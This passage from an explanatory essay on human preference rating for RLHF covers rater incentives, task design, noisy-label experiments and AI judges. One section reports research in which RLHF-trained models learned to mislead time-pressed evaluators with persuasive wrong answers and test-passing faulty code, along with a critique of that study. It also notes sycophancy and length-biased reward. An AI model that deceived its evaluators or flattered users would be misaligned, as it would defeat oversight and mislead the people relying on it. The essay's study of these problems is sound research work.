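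### Telling raters what the work is for

People may also work harder if they think the work matters. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2013) describes an experiment in which about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers labelled medical images. One group was told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. A control group was given no explanation. A third group was also given no explanation, but was told that the researchers would throw their work away.

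People who knew the purpose of the task were more likely to take part and labelled more images than the control group, but their labels were not significantly better. Those who expected the researchers to discard their work labelled as many images as the control group, but less well.

In a 2011 experiment on the same platform, Jakob Rogstadius and colleagues had more success improving quality by presenting a task as a way to help others. But in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment the same year, purely social incentives did less well than the best schemes involving pay. All these experiments used short tasks, so they don't show whether a sense of purpose would last through months of comparing chatbot answers.

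The finding that discarding people's work does harm may be the more useful one for RLHF. Raters who suspect that the company will discard an early batch may take less care over it, and the company may then judge them by unusually poor work. Showing raters how earlier feedback changed the instructions or the model could help.

Knowing the purpose could also discourage people. In the survey by the communications workers' union CWA, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% to replace their own. Nearly three-quarters worried that AI would help spread disinformation. The union did not measure how carefully respondents worked. Someone who worries about disinformation may take extra care over false claims, but someone who expects the model to take their job has less reason to improve it.

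### Recruitment by talent brokers

Many raters now find work through companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which recruit professionals for AI developers' projects. Bianet reports that applicants have a video interview with an AI avatar. The software assesses the technical depth of their answers, counts words such as "um" and "like", and measures how fast they speak. It is also supposed to judge how logically they think from their rhythm and pronunciation.

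Anthropic also treated fluency as a sign of good judgement, but its researchers read conversations that people had written as part of the job. Speaking speed has no obvious connection with noticing a false legal deadline. People who are nervous or interviewing in a second language may speak haltingly and still read carefully.

Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that it accepts the right ones. It could test this by hiring some people with lower interview scores and comparing everyone's later results on gold questions and repeated pairs.

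Some raters get little help after they pass the interview. Victoria, the communications expert whose paid hours collapsed, told Bianet that her training was isolating and lacked human guidance. Her project had a Slack channel, but team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and some wrote "No DMs!" or "Don't tag me!" on their profiles. Even careful raters have to guess what a criterion means if they can't find out. OpenAI had kept its InstructGPT team small partly to avoid this kind of breakdown in communication.

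Confidentiality makes it harder for workers to discuss such problems. Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy, since the tasks may reveal what they are building. Secrecy also makes it harder for raters to identify gold questions together. But Chandler and Kapelner's results suggest that fewer people will want to do the work if secrecy keeps them from knowing what it is for. Workers' own privacy has been less well protected. According to Bianet, Mercor faced several class actions in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

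Projects can also end without warning. A worker Bianet calls Deniz spent two years on a 30-person team for the Russian technology company Yandex. The pay was lower than at Mercor or Outlier, but the team leaders were good and the work seemed stable. Then everyone received an email saying the project was over.

The risk that a project will end soon can weaken raters' incentive to work carefully. Suppose a job pays $200 a week more than a rater could earn elsewhere, and one careless week adds five percentage points to the risk of dismissal. If the project has a 2% chance of ending each week anyway, the rater can expect about 50 more weeks, worth $10,000 in extra pay, so a careless week costs $500 on average. If that chance is 25%, the rater can expect only four more weeks, worth $800, and the same carelessness costs $40.

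Fear of dismissal may make people try harder for a while. Workers on Victoria's project worried that they could lose their jobs over a single poorly rated task. But frightened workers may choose whatever they think a reviewer wants, or hand the work to a chatbot, as "Carol" did.

Bianet's account relies mainly on two anonymous workers and includes no measure of their ratings, so it doesn't show that job insecurity made the data worse. A broker could test this by promising a month's notice to a random half of its raters and comparing the two groups' work.

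## Can the rating task be designed to draw out more thought?

A company can also change the question it asks. A rater who only has to click A or B can finish the landlord comparison after a glance. A rater who must also write down what supports each legal claim at least has to find the 30-day deadline before moving on.

### WebGPT's seven steps

Nakano and colleagues wanted to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible. WebGPT's answers came with references, which were passages that the model had quoted from web pages. The instructions took raters through the following steps:

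1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim in the answer is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on coherence, on unsupported and irrelevant information, and on the usefulness of the rest.
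7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall, on a five-point scale.

In the last step, raters used their own judgement but gave most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, and then to whether it answered the core question.

Raters only had to decide whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, because the researchers thought that checking its truth independently would be difficult and subjective. In the landlord example, answer A would need a source for its deadline, and the rater might see that the source covered only one state, unless the quoted passage left out the state's name. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards models for choosing references that raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence. Raters also found it hard to spot subtle fabrications.

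The conventional advice is to keep labelling tasks quick and repeatable, but the researchers doubted they could easily break theirs into much simpler ones. They don't explain why in detail. One reason may be that the final choice depends on all the earlier steps, so a second worker who made only that choice would still have to read both answers.

For most of the project, the software required every step on only a tenth of comparisons. On the others, raters could skip everything except the final rating. If the software picked that tenth at random, comparing the two sets of final ratings would show whether the extra steps changed people's choices.

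Training used only the final rating, so the first six steps could help only by improving that rating. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the raters' other answers, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. WebGPT's raters agreed about as often as InstructGPT's did, but WebGPT's answers may have been harder to compare.

At ten minutes each, the project's 21,500 comparisons took nearly 3,600 hours. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%. Extra steps that doubled the time per comparison would have to raise accuracy by more than that to be a better use of the money.

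### What raters write when asked for a reason

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Nvidia, asked raters to explain their choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They had Scale AI send each pair of responses to three to five people. Each person scored both responses on five qualities, chose the better one, said how much better it was, and wrote a reason. The reasons averaged about four sentences.

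The researchers mainly checked the format of the reasons. They discarded the 7.6% that didn't say which response was better. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses, and others called the responses equal, which the form did not allow. For one version of the dataset, the researchers also picked one reason per pair, from a rater whose choice matched the overall result. Neither step shows whether a reason was true or whether the rater thought of it before choosing.

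A language model then sorted the reasons by topic. Correctness came up in 61.4% of them, and stylistic qualities such as friendliness in only 5.9%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. However, raters may not write down what actually swayed them. Someone drawn to the landlord answer A by its length and warmth could call it "more informative", and informativeness came up in 63.7% of the reasons.

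The researchers also trained models to choose between responses, with and without the written reasons. They tested these models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers:

| What the model learned to write | Overall score | Difficult chat comparisons | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice and the full reason | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| The choice in a short statement | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
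| Only which response was better | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

Training on full reasons lowered the overall score, mainly because scores fell in mathematics and coding. It helped a little on difficult chat comparisons, which most resembled the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that a larger dataset or more structured reasons could give a different result.

This experiment can't show whether writing reasons makes people choose more carefully, because every rater had to write a reason. Even the model in the bottom row learned from people who had explained their choices.

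### Copying out the evidence

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, compared judgements with and without reasons. They collected about 10,000 judgements from Mechanical Turk workers on how relevant web pages were to search topics. In one version of the task, workers gave only a rating. In another, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it.

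Workers who had to paste an excerpt gave more accurate ratings, measured against those of trained assessors, even when the researchers made no use of the excerpts. The version without excerpts was already a strong baseline, doing slightly better than a carefully designed task from an earlier study that had reached 80–82% accuracy. Among workers who had done at least 20 tasks, a task took an average of 29 seconds with excerpts and 27 without. But people who stay for 20 tasks may be those who find the work easiest.

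*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the project, suggests why the requirement helped. Clicking at random is easy, but finding a plausible excerpt to support a random rating may take as much work as judging honestly. Software can also check that the excerpt comes from the page. Free comments are harder to check, and a 2009 study by Alonso found that many workers wrote something unhelpful when they had to comment.

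Asking raters for an excerpt works better when they are judging relevance than when they are choosing between two answers. A relevant page usually contains a passage that shows its relevance, but one answer may be better because the other leaves something out. For the landlord comparison, a company could ask raters for the most doubtful claim in each answer and a link that confirms or refutes it. This would require more work from a rater who had only noticed the layout.

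### Would more ratings be a better buy?

A rater can also choose first and invent a reason afterwards. In one sample reason from Wang and colleagues' guidelines, both responses are correct, but one has better style and formatting and gives additional facts. A rater could write that about many pairs without checking any facts, or have a chatbot write it.

Asking raters for reasons also costs money, though estimates vary. Kutlu and colleagues cite a study in which marking the phrases that supported each judgement of a film review doubled the time taken. In *ER-Test* (2022), researchers paid crowd workers $0.25 for a label and $0.35 for a label with an explanation, based on rough estimates of the time needed. Agreement was no better with explanations (kappa 0.70, against 0.74 without), but the researchers had removed low-effort workers by hand, so there was less carelessness left to prevent.

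The earlier rule that a vote's information is roughly proportional to η² shows how much reasons would have to improve effort to justify their cost. Suppose raters have an effort level of 0.6 when they don't give reasons:

| Where the estimate comes from | Extra cost of reasons | Effort level needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell and colleagues' experienced workers | 7% | 0.62 |
| Prices in *ER-Test* | 40% | 0.71 |
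| The film-review study | 100% | 0.85 |

A four-sentence reason might take two and a half minutes to type, which would be close to the middle row for a six-minute comparison.

The calculation assumes that careless raters guess at random. If they all take the same shortcut, collecting more votes can make the wrong answer more likely to win. Suppose 80% of hurried raters miss the flaw in the landlord answer and choose A. A majority of three such raters will choose A about 90% of the time. A company would do better to pay one person to look up the deadline.

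When raters' mistakes are random, it is hard to get more accuracy from one slow judgement than from several quick votes. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, pooling three votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so a single judgement that took three times as long would have to reach 77% to be as good a use of rater time. On a subset of comparisons, even the researchers agreed with one another less than 77% of the time until they discussed them.

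McDonnell and colleagues had one worker rate a page and paste in an excerpt, then had a second worker confirm or correct the rating. With the same number of workers and at the same cost, this gave better results than separate ratings with excerpts. It is the closest of these experiments to an equal-cost test, although it compares two ways of using several people rather than one long judgement with several short ones. The excerpt may have helped by giving the second worker something specific to check.

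More time does not always lead to better ratings. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) cites research in which a time limit improved relevance judgements, and research in which asking for a justification did. A time limit may keep raters focused when a quick reading is enough, but it won't help when they need to look something up, such as a law.

Asking raters to edit the better answer could also make them read it more closely. They have to decide what is wrong with it before they can correct it, and the corrected version gives the model a good example to imitate. But a rater in a hurry can fix a comma and miss a more serious error, such as a wrong deadline.

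### Separate scores and strength of preference

With separate scores, a rater can mark answer A in the landlord example as helpful but inaccurate. The developer can then see what the rater was trading off, which isn't visible from a single click.

Separate scores don't necessarily make a better reward model. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to predict all five scores got 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained on the helpfulness score alone got 93.0. Both models used ratings from people who had given all five scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether thinking about correctness separately made them judge helpfulness more carefully.

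Comparisons also capture differences that scores miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters as a group still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training on helpfulness scores first and preferences afterwards gave the best results.

A company can also ask how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues gave a "much better" choice three times the weight of a "slightly better" one in training, which raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. Another way of using the same information brought no overall gain. However, a rater can click "much better" as quickly as "slightly better". Kaufmann and colleagues found that stated strength improved accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points in the MultiPref dataset, which could easily be due to chance. Agreement among the four raters, which draws on several separate judgements, improved accuracy by 3.0 points.

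### Should raters be able to say "cannot tell"?

McDonnell and colleagues left out a neutral option because they saw it as an easy way for raters to avoid choosing. Wang and colleagues did the same, hoping that raters would look more closely at small differences. Their raters could reject both responses, but only if both were very bad.

In 22% of the pairs, the raters' choices still cancelled out and the average preference rounded to zero. The researchers removed these pairs, along with a tenth of the tasks where ratings were too far apart, and ignored outlying ratings. Together, these filtering steps raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

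Raters who are unsure have to guess if they are forced to choose. If they can answer "cannot tell" instead, they may mean that the answers are equally good or that they don't know enough to judge, and a company should treat these cases differently. Counting each rater who doesn't understand the question as half a vote for each side, as WebGPT did with ties, shrinks the reward gap between the answers just as guessing would. Leaving these raters out keeps the gap based on those who understood the question.

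A separate button for each meaning would solve this, but careless raters could press either one to avoid work. Asking them what information is missing would make that shortcut less tempting.

### Highlighting and screen layout

A better interface can save raters effort on searching and leave them more for judging. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune tested this with six trained raters at Google in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (2023). The raters had complained that the text was hard to read and that they could not highlight words. In the new interface, selecting a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and its summaries.

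Average agreement (kappa) fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one, although it rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items. The researchers had also changed the task. Raters had previously picked the best of five summaries, and now they ranked as many of the best ones as they liked. They had also used the old screen for at least six months. The study therefore can't show whether highlighting helped or hurt.

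All six raters said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect raters may have felt they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs. A company that asks its raters about a new rating interface should also check how they use it.

Tools that highlight shared words are popular, but they can encourage raters to rely too much on spotting copied text, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected their own raters had done. A tool that showed the source passage behind each claim would give raters more reason to compare meanings.

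### Who makes the judgement in a scoring guide?

In their guide, Wang and colleagues told raters to consider first whether a response followed the instructions, then whether it was correct, and then its formatting and clarity. If a question had no definite answer, raters were to prefer the response that expressed uncertainty. Under these rules, a rater who discovers that the deadline varies should prefer B in the landlord comparison. OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training data could lead the same rater to prefer A. In both cases, the guide's writers decided how much accuracy should count, but the rater still has to look up the law.

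A longer guide doesn't always help with that work. In early trials, McDonnell and colleagues gave workers detailed definitions and examples for each grade of relevance. Workers disliked the extra reading and felt less sure where a page belonged. New borderline cases kept appearing, so the researchers switched to short instructions and everyday labels such as "Probably Relevant". They note that Google's very detailed guidelines for judging search results still contain the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times.

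A guide for a single prompt, like the rubrics now common in training, can add knowledge that raters lack. A housing lawyer could write that a good answer to the deposit question must say the deadline depends on location. Raters, or a language model, could then check many answers for this without researching the law. The scores would reflect the lawyer's knowledge, but the raters wouldn't have to think harder.

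The guide also fixes the lawyer's judgement in advance. An answer that warned of a risk the lawyer hadn't thought of would get no credit for it, while one that mentioned location could pass despite bad advice elsewhere. The lawyer may also rush the guide or use a chatbot to draft it. If the company scores 50 answers with the guide, one careless line can distort all 50 scores, whereas a careless click affects one comparison. Before using the guide, the company could have a second lawyer rank a few answers without seeing the guide, then check whether the guide puts them in the same order.

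## How much does careful rating improve the trained model?

How much careful rating improves the model depends on what careless raters do instead of judging. If they guess, the developer mainly needs more ratings to reach the same result. If many of them use the same shortcut, extra ratings can train the model more strongly to produce what the shortcut favors instead of better responses.

### Guessing and choosing by length

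Suppose one answer is short and good, the other is long and padded, and careful raters choose the short one 70% of the time. Its share of the votes then depends on how many ratings are careless and on what the careless raters do:

| Careless ratings | Votes for the short answer if careless raters guess | Votes for the short answer if careless raters pick the longer one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
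| 20% | 66% | 56% |
| 29% | 64% | 50% |
| 40% | 62% | 42% |
| 60% | 58% | 28% |

Suppose the shorter of two answers gets 70% of careful ratings. Adding random guesses moves that share towards 50% but never below it. If a fraction s of all ratings instead go to the longer answer regardless of quality, the shorter answer's share falls to 0.7(1 − s), and it loses its majority once s exceeds about 29%.

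Collecting more ratings helps when some raters guess, but hurts when they pick the longer answer instead. If 40% of raters guess, the short answer wins a majority of 11 votes about 80% of the time and a majority of 101 votes about 99% of the time. If 40% pick the longer answer, the short answer wins 29% of the time with 11 votes and only 5% with 101.

When the longer answer is also better, careless raters who favor length happen to choose correctly, and the better answer gets 82% of the votes. A reward model can reproduce both the 42% and the 82% by adding 0.60 to an answer's score for being better and 0.92 for being longer. The language model would then get more reward by adding words than by improving the content.

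If the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, raters who guess and raters who always choose the longer answer pick the worse one equally often. If 40% of ratings are careless, either kind of carelessness adds wrong choices amounting to 20% of the dataset. A developer therefore can't tell from the overall error rate how much harm to expect.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Most experiments on this question simulate careless raters. Researchers take labels they treat as correct, reverse some of them, and train a model on the result. Since half of guesses are right, reversing 10% of the labels corresponds to guessing on 20% of comparisons, or an effort level of 0.8.

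Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used T5-Large, a small Google model, to write summaries and chatbot replies. A much larger reward model labelled the better response in each pair, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, trained T5-Large on them with DPO, and measured how often the large reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of the version before DPO.

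| Wrong labels | Equivalent share of guesses | What happened to the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | Up to 60% | Each extra 10 points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Above 80% | Another 10 points of wrong labels could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | 90% | The trained model still won more than half the time |
| 50% | 100% | The trained model won less than half the time |

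By these figures, if raters guessed on a fifth of comparisons, the trained model's win rate would fall by fewer than 10 points. Even raters who guessed nine times in ten would supply some useful information. The win rate drops steeply when almost all the ratings are guesses.

Newer experiments also find that wrong labels make the trained model worse. *PORT* (2026) proposes a training method that gives some words in a response more weight than others, and it tested standard DPO on Anthropic's preference data as a baseline. When the share of reversed labels rose from 20% to 40%, the DPO model's score from an automatic evaluator fell from 0.45 to 0.38. This score isn't a win rate, so the drop can't be compared directly with the earlier study's.

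*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested whether more data can make up for random errors. The researchers trained models of several sizes on 300,000 simulated comparisons, 33.6% of them mislabeled. Performance followed the same general trend as without errors, though slightly less closely. Their theory predicts that when labels are noisy, the trend appears only with more comparisons, and they suggest that the errors need extra samples to average out. This fits the example above, in which guesses became harmless as votes accumulated.

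### Correcting for errors in training

Some training methods try to undo the effect of wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one called robust DPO. It assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. Write L(chosen) for the usual training loss and L(reversed) for the loss if the rater had made the opposite choice. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × L(chosen) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

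On average, this has the same effect as replacing an observed vote share q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When 40% of raters guess, ε is 0.2 and the short answer gets 62% of the votes. The formula gives (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6, or 70%, which is the share it would have gotten from careful raters. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

The same correction makes the result less accurate when raters choose by length. The short answer then gets 42% of the votes, and the formula turns this into (0.42 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 37%. The formula corrects for random errors, which would make a preference for the long answer look weaker than it is, so here it increases the raters' mistake.

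Raters who always click left are much easier to correct for than raters who favor longer responses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) considers labels that are reversed more often in one direction than in the other, including the extreme case where every error goes the same way. It proves that such errors are equivalent to ordinary random error when each side is equally likely to hold the preferred response. A company can meet that condition by shuffling the sides, but this doesn't correct a bias toward length, because a response is equally long on either side.

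### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of labeling error. In one, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In another, errors were more common when the responses were close in quality. In the third, they added a random amount to each response's score before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, so they concluded that the rate mattered more than the type.

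That conclusion holds only for the three types of error they tested, none of which made raters favour longer, warmer or more confident responses. *PORT* also compares uniform errors with "systematic" errors, which depend on the difference in quality between the two responses, but these don't favour a visible feature of the text either. They are realistic, because people find close pairs harder to judge, but they leave out the shortcuts that can lead most raters to choose the worse response.

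Estimates of real error rates are also hard to interpret. Gao, Alon and Metzler put the usual share of noisy preferences at 20–40% and cite a study in which crowd workers' choices were wrong 19–37% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says 5–20% covers most cases. The higher figures count disagreement with a reference, such as an expert, as error. By that standard, even OpenAI's summarisation researchers, who agreed with one another 73% of the time, would have been wrong in about 27% of cases.

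Real raters can also be wrong more often than chance. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) used two datasets of people's preferences about a simulated robot hand, in which 60% and 55% of the choices contradicted the score that the robot was supposed to maximise. Random choices would contradict it about half the time, so unless the datasets are very small, the raters were probably judging something else. The researchers then reversed labels at random in a different robot task, which reproduced the high error rate but not its cause. A developer who knew that 60% of labels were wrong could cut the error rate to 40% by reversing all of them, but reversing random labels would not help.

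Even a well-managed team's ratings can produce a reward model with a strong length bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then had other people and their larger reward model compare the two versions. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit had made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. The raters' own taste for longer summaries may have contributed, but a reward model can also rely too heavily on length if longer summaries in its training data were often better.

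Reinforcement learning can magnify such errors. In the same project, a little training against the reward model improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less, even as the reward model scored them higher. A test of the reward model on ordinary pairs may therefore understate how much its errors will harm the finished language model.

### When leaving out weaker raters did not help

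Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the worst raters did not improve the reward model. They also tried removing low-confidence choices. Raters had marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers set a threshold for each rater so that choices above it should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Choices below the threshold were less useful than the others, but the reward model still did better with them than without them.

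A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a quarter of the ratings come from weaker raters who agree with the researchers 65% of the time, and the rest come from raters who agree 76% of the time. The average is then about 73%, as it was in the project. Let a group's signal be twice its agreement rate, minus one, so raters who choose at random have a signal of 0. The weaker group has a signal of 0.30, the stronger group 0.52, and the whole team 0.465.

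If errors are random, the information in a dataset is roughly proportional to the number of ratings times the square of the average signal:

| What the company does | Relative information |
|---|---|
| Keeps every rating | 1 × 0.465² = 0.216 |
| Drops the weaker quarter | 0.75 × 0.52² = 0.203 |
| Keeps everyone but gives weaker raters' choices 58% of the normal weight | 0.225 |

Dropping the weaker raters loses a little information. Dropping them would help only if they agreed with the researchers less than about 62% of the time, and even the least proficient raters agreed with them about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs. Giving the weaker raters' choices less weight is slightly better than keeping them at full weight or removing them.

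The differences are also small enough to miss. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, so losing a quarter of them would lower it by roughly half a percentage point.

OpenAI's screening and dismissals had probably reduced the possible benefit further, because the raters the researchers tried excluding were the weakest members of a good team. On an unscreened crowd platform, some raters may do no better than chance, and removing them would lose no useful data. Agreement rates are also a poor measure of how careful a rater is.

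The experiment provides less evidence about shortcuts, because Stiennon and colleagues judged the reward model by how well it predicted raters' choices. If most raters had favoured long summaries, a reward model that learned to do the same would have scored well, and removing the few raters who didn't could even have raised its score. Filtering changed many of the majority verdicts in PluriHarms, but the new verdicts weren't necessarily better.

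Gao, Alon and Metzler got better results by filtering out uncertain pairs, even though this removed more than half the data at the setting that worked consistently well. Filtering helped when errors were concentrated in close calls or came from inaccurate scores, but not when they were equally likely in all pairs. However, they measured certainty with the same reward model that defined the right answers. A company has no such model, and would hardly need raters if it did.

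### Careful people can still approve wrong answers

Raters still make some mistakes when they try hard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge language models' answers from before and after RLHF.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These raters could consult the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write tests and run the program, and they earned $9 for a fully confident correct judgement and $1 for a fully confident wrong one.

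The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from users' choices between chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For the programming task, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
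|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often people approved the output | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point fall for the Chatbot Arena reward. In the task-specific setting, people did worse than chance.

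The evaluators don't seem to have become lazier. On the passage questions, they used the full three minutes before and after RLHF. On programs written by the RLHF-trained models, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote, and the code was harder to read.

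A larger bonus could hardly have solved this, because the evaluators had three minutes to read passages that take about 15. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,800 words, and the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The correct answers came from people without a time limit, so more time would probably have helped, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit or compare people with different levels of skill.

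### Was the training realistic?

The human results depend on models whose training has drawn serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether it was true.

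Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original result, where the reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the passages again, it learned little beyond guessing, although correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, while the choice of model or the way they prompted it may explain the original decline in correctness.

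The critics tested only the Chatbot Arena setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the latest models. Cut-off text also affected about a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team defending their setup. They said that common training software often cuts texts short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The point about software may be true of smaller companies. The point about time makes the experiment more relevant to hurried rating than to RLHF in general, because a rater who hasn't read the passage can only reward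 arguments that sound good.

The study is still good evidence that paid people with a reason to be accurate can accept persuasive wrong answers when they have little time, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces models that mislead them.

Raters can also reward an undesirable trait because they sincerely like it. Lambert notes that sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, reflects human tendencies that developers may not think to mention in their instructions. He considers a taste for long answers easier to detect and correct. His book gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model validated users' grandiose claims. *Is the evidence … valid?* attributes misleading behaviour in real products to training on users' feedback, which it distinguishes from training on paid raters' feedback. A user who wrote the grandiose claim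 has more reason to enjoy the praise than a stranger does, and Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how such tendencies pass from preference data into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

### Can AI judges replace careful raters?

AI feedback is cheap enough to make the problem of getting careful human ratings seem outdated. It also avoids the fatigue and rushing that can affect human raters paid by the task. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models.

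Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found that AI could do most of the rating but still needed some human help. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model rates every comparison, following a description of the task and some examples.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these ratings and look for comparisons on which it disagrees with the original rating. If the disagreement is very strong, they reverse the rating.
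3. People rate a selection of the remaining doubtful comparisons.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human ratings and the AI ratings that look most reliable, then repeat the process.

On Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summarisation data, this method matched the accuracy of full human rating with only 6–7% of the human work. Language models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on the fully human data, possibly because the process corrected some of the raters' mistakes.

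With so few comparisons left for people, a company can afford much more care on each one. For the price of rating everything once, it could collect about 15 ratings of every comparison that needs a person, or pay one person to spend an hour and a half on a six-minute task. But these are the comparisons the AI found hard, where a rater's shortcut is likely to do the most damage. If the AI wrongly prefers the long landlord answer and the rater also chooses by length, the human check makes the wrong choice look more reliable.

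In older figures collected by Gao, Alon and Metzler, AI judges made errors about as often as people. On one chatbot benchmark, AI judges disagreed with the reference 15–34% of the time, and crowd workers 19–37%. Judges have improved since then, but a developer needs trusted human answers to measure by how much. Collecting more AI ratings won't reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

Careless human ratings can make this test favour the wrong judge. In the earlier example, 40% of raters choose by length and the rest pick the better answer 70% of the time. If the longer answer is better in half the pairs, an AI judge that always identifies the better answer will match these raters 62% of the time, while a judge that always picks the longer answer will match them 70% of the time. A company that chose its judge by agreement would pick the second one. It could avoid this by testing both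 judges on pairs where the longer answer is worse, using ratings from people who had time to check the content.
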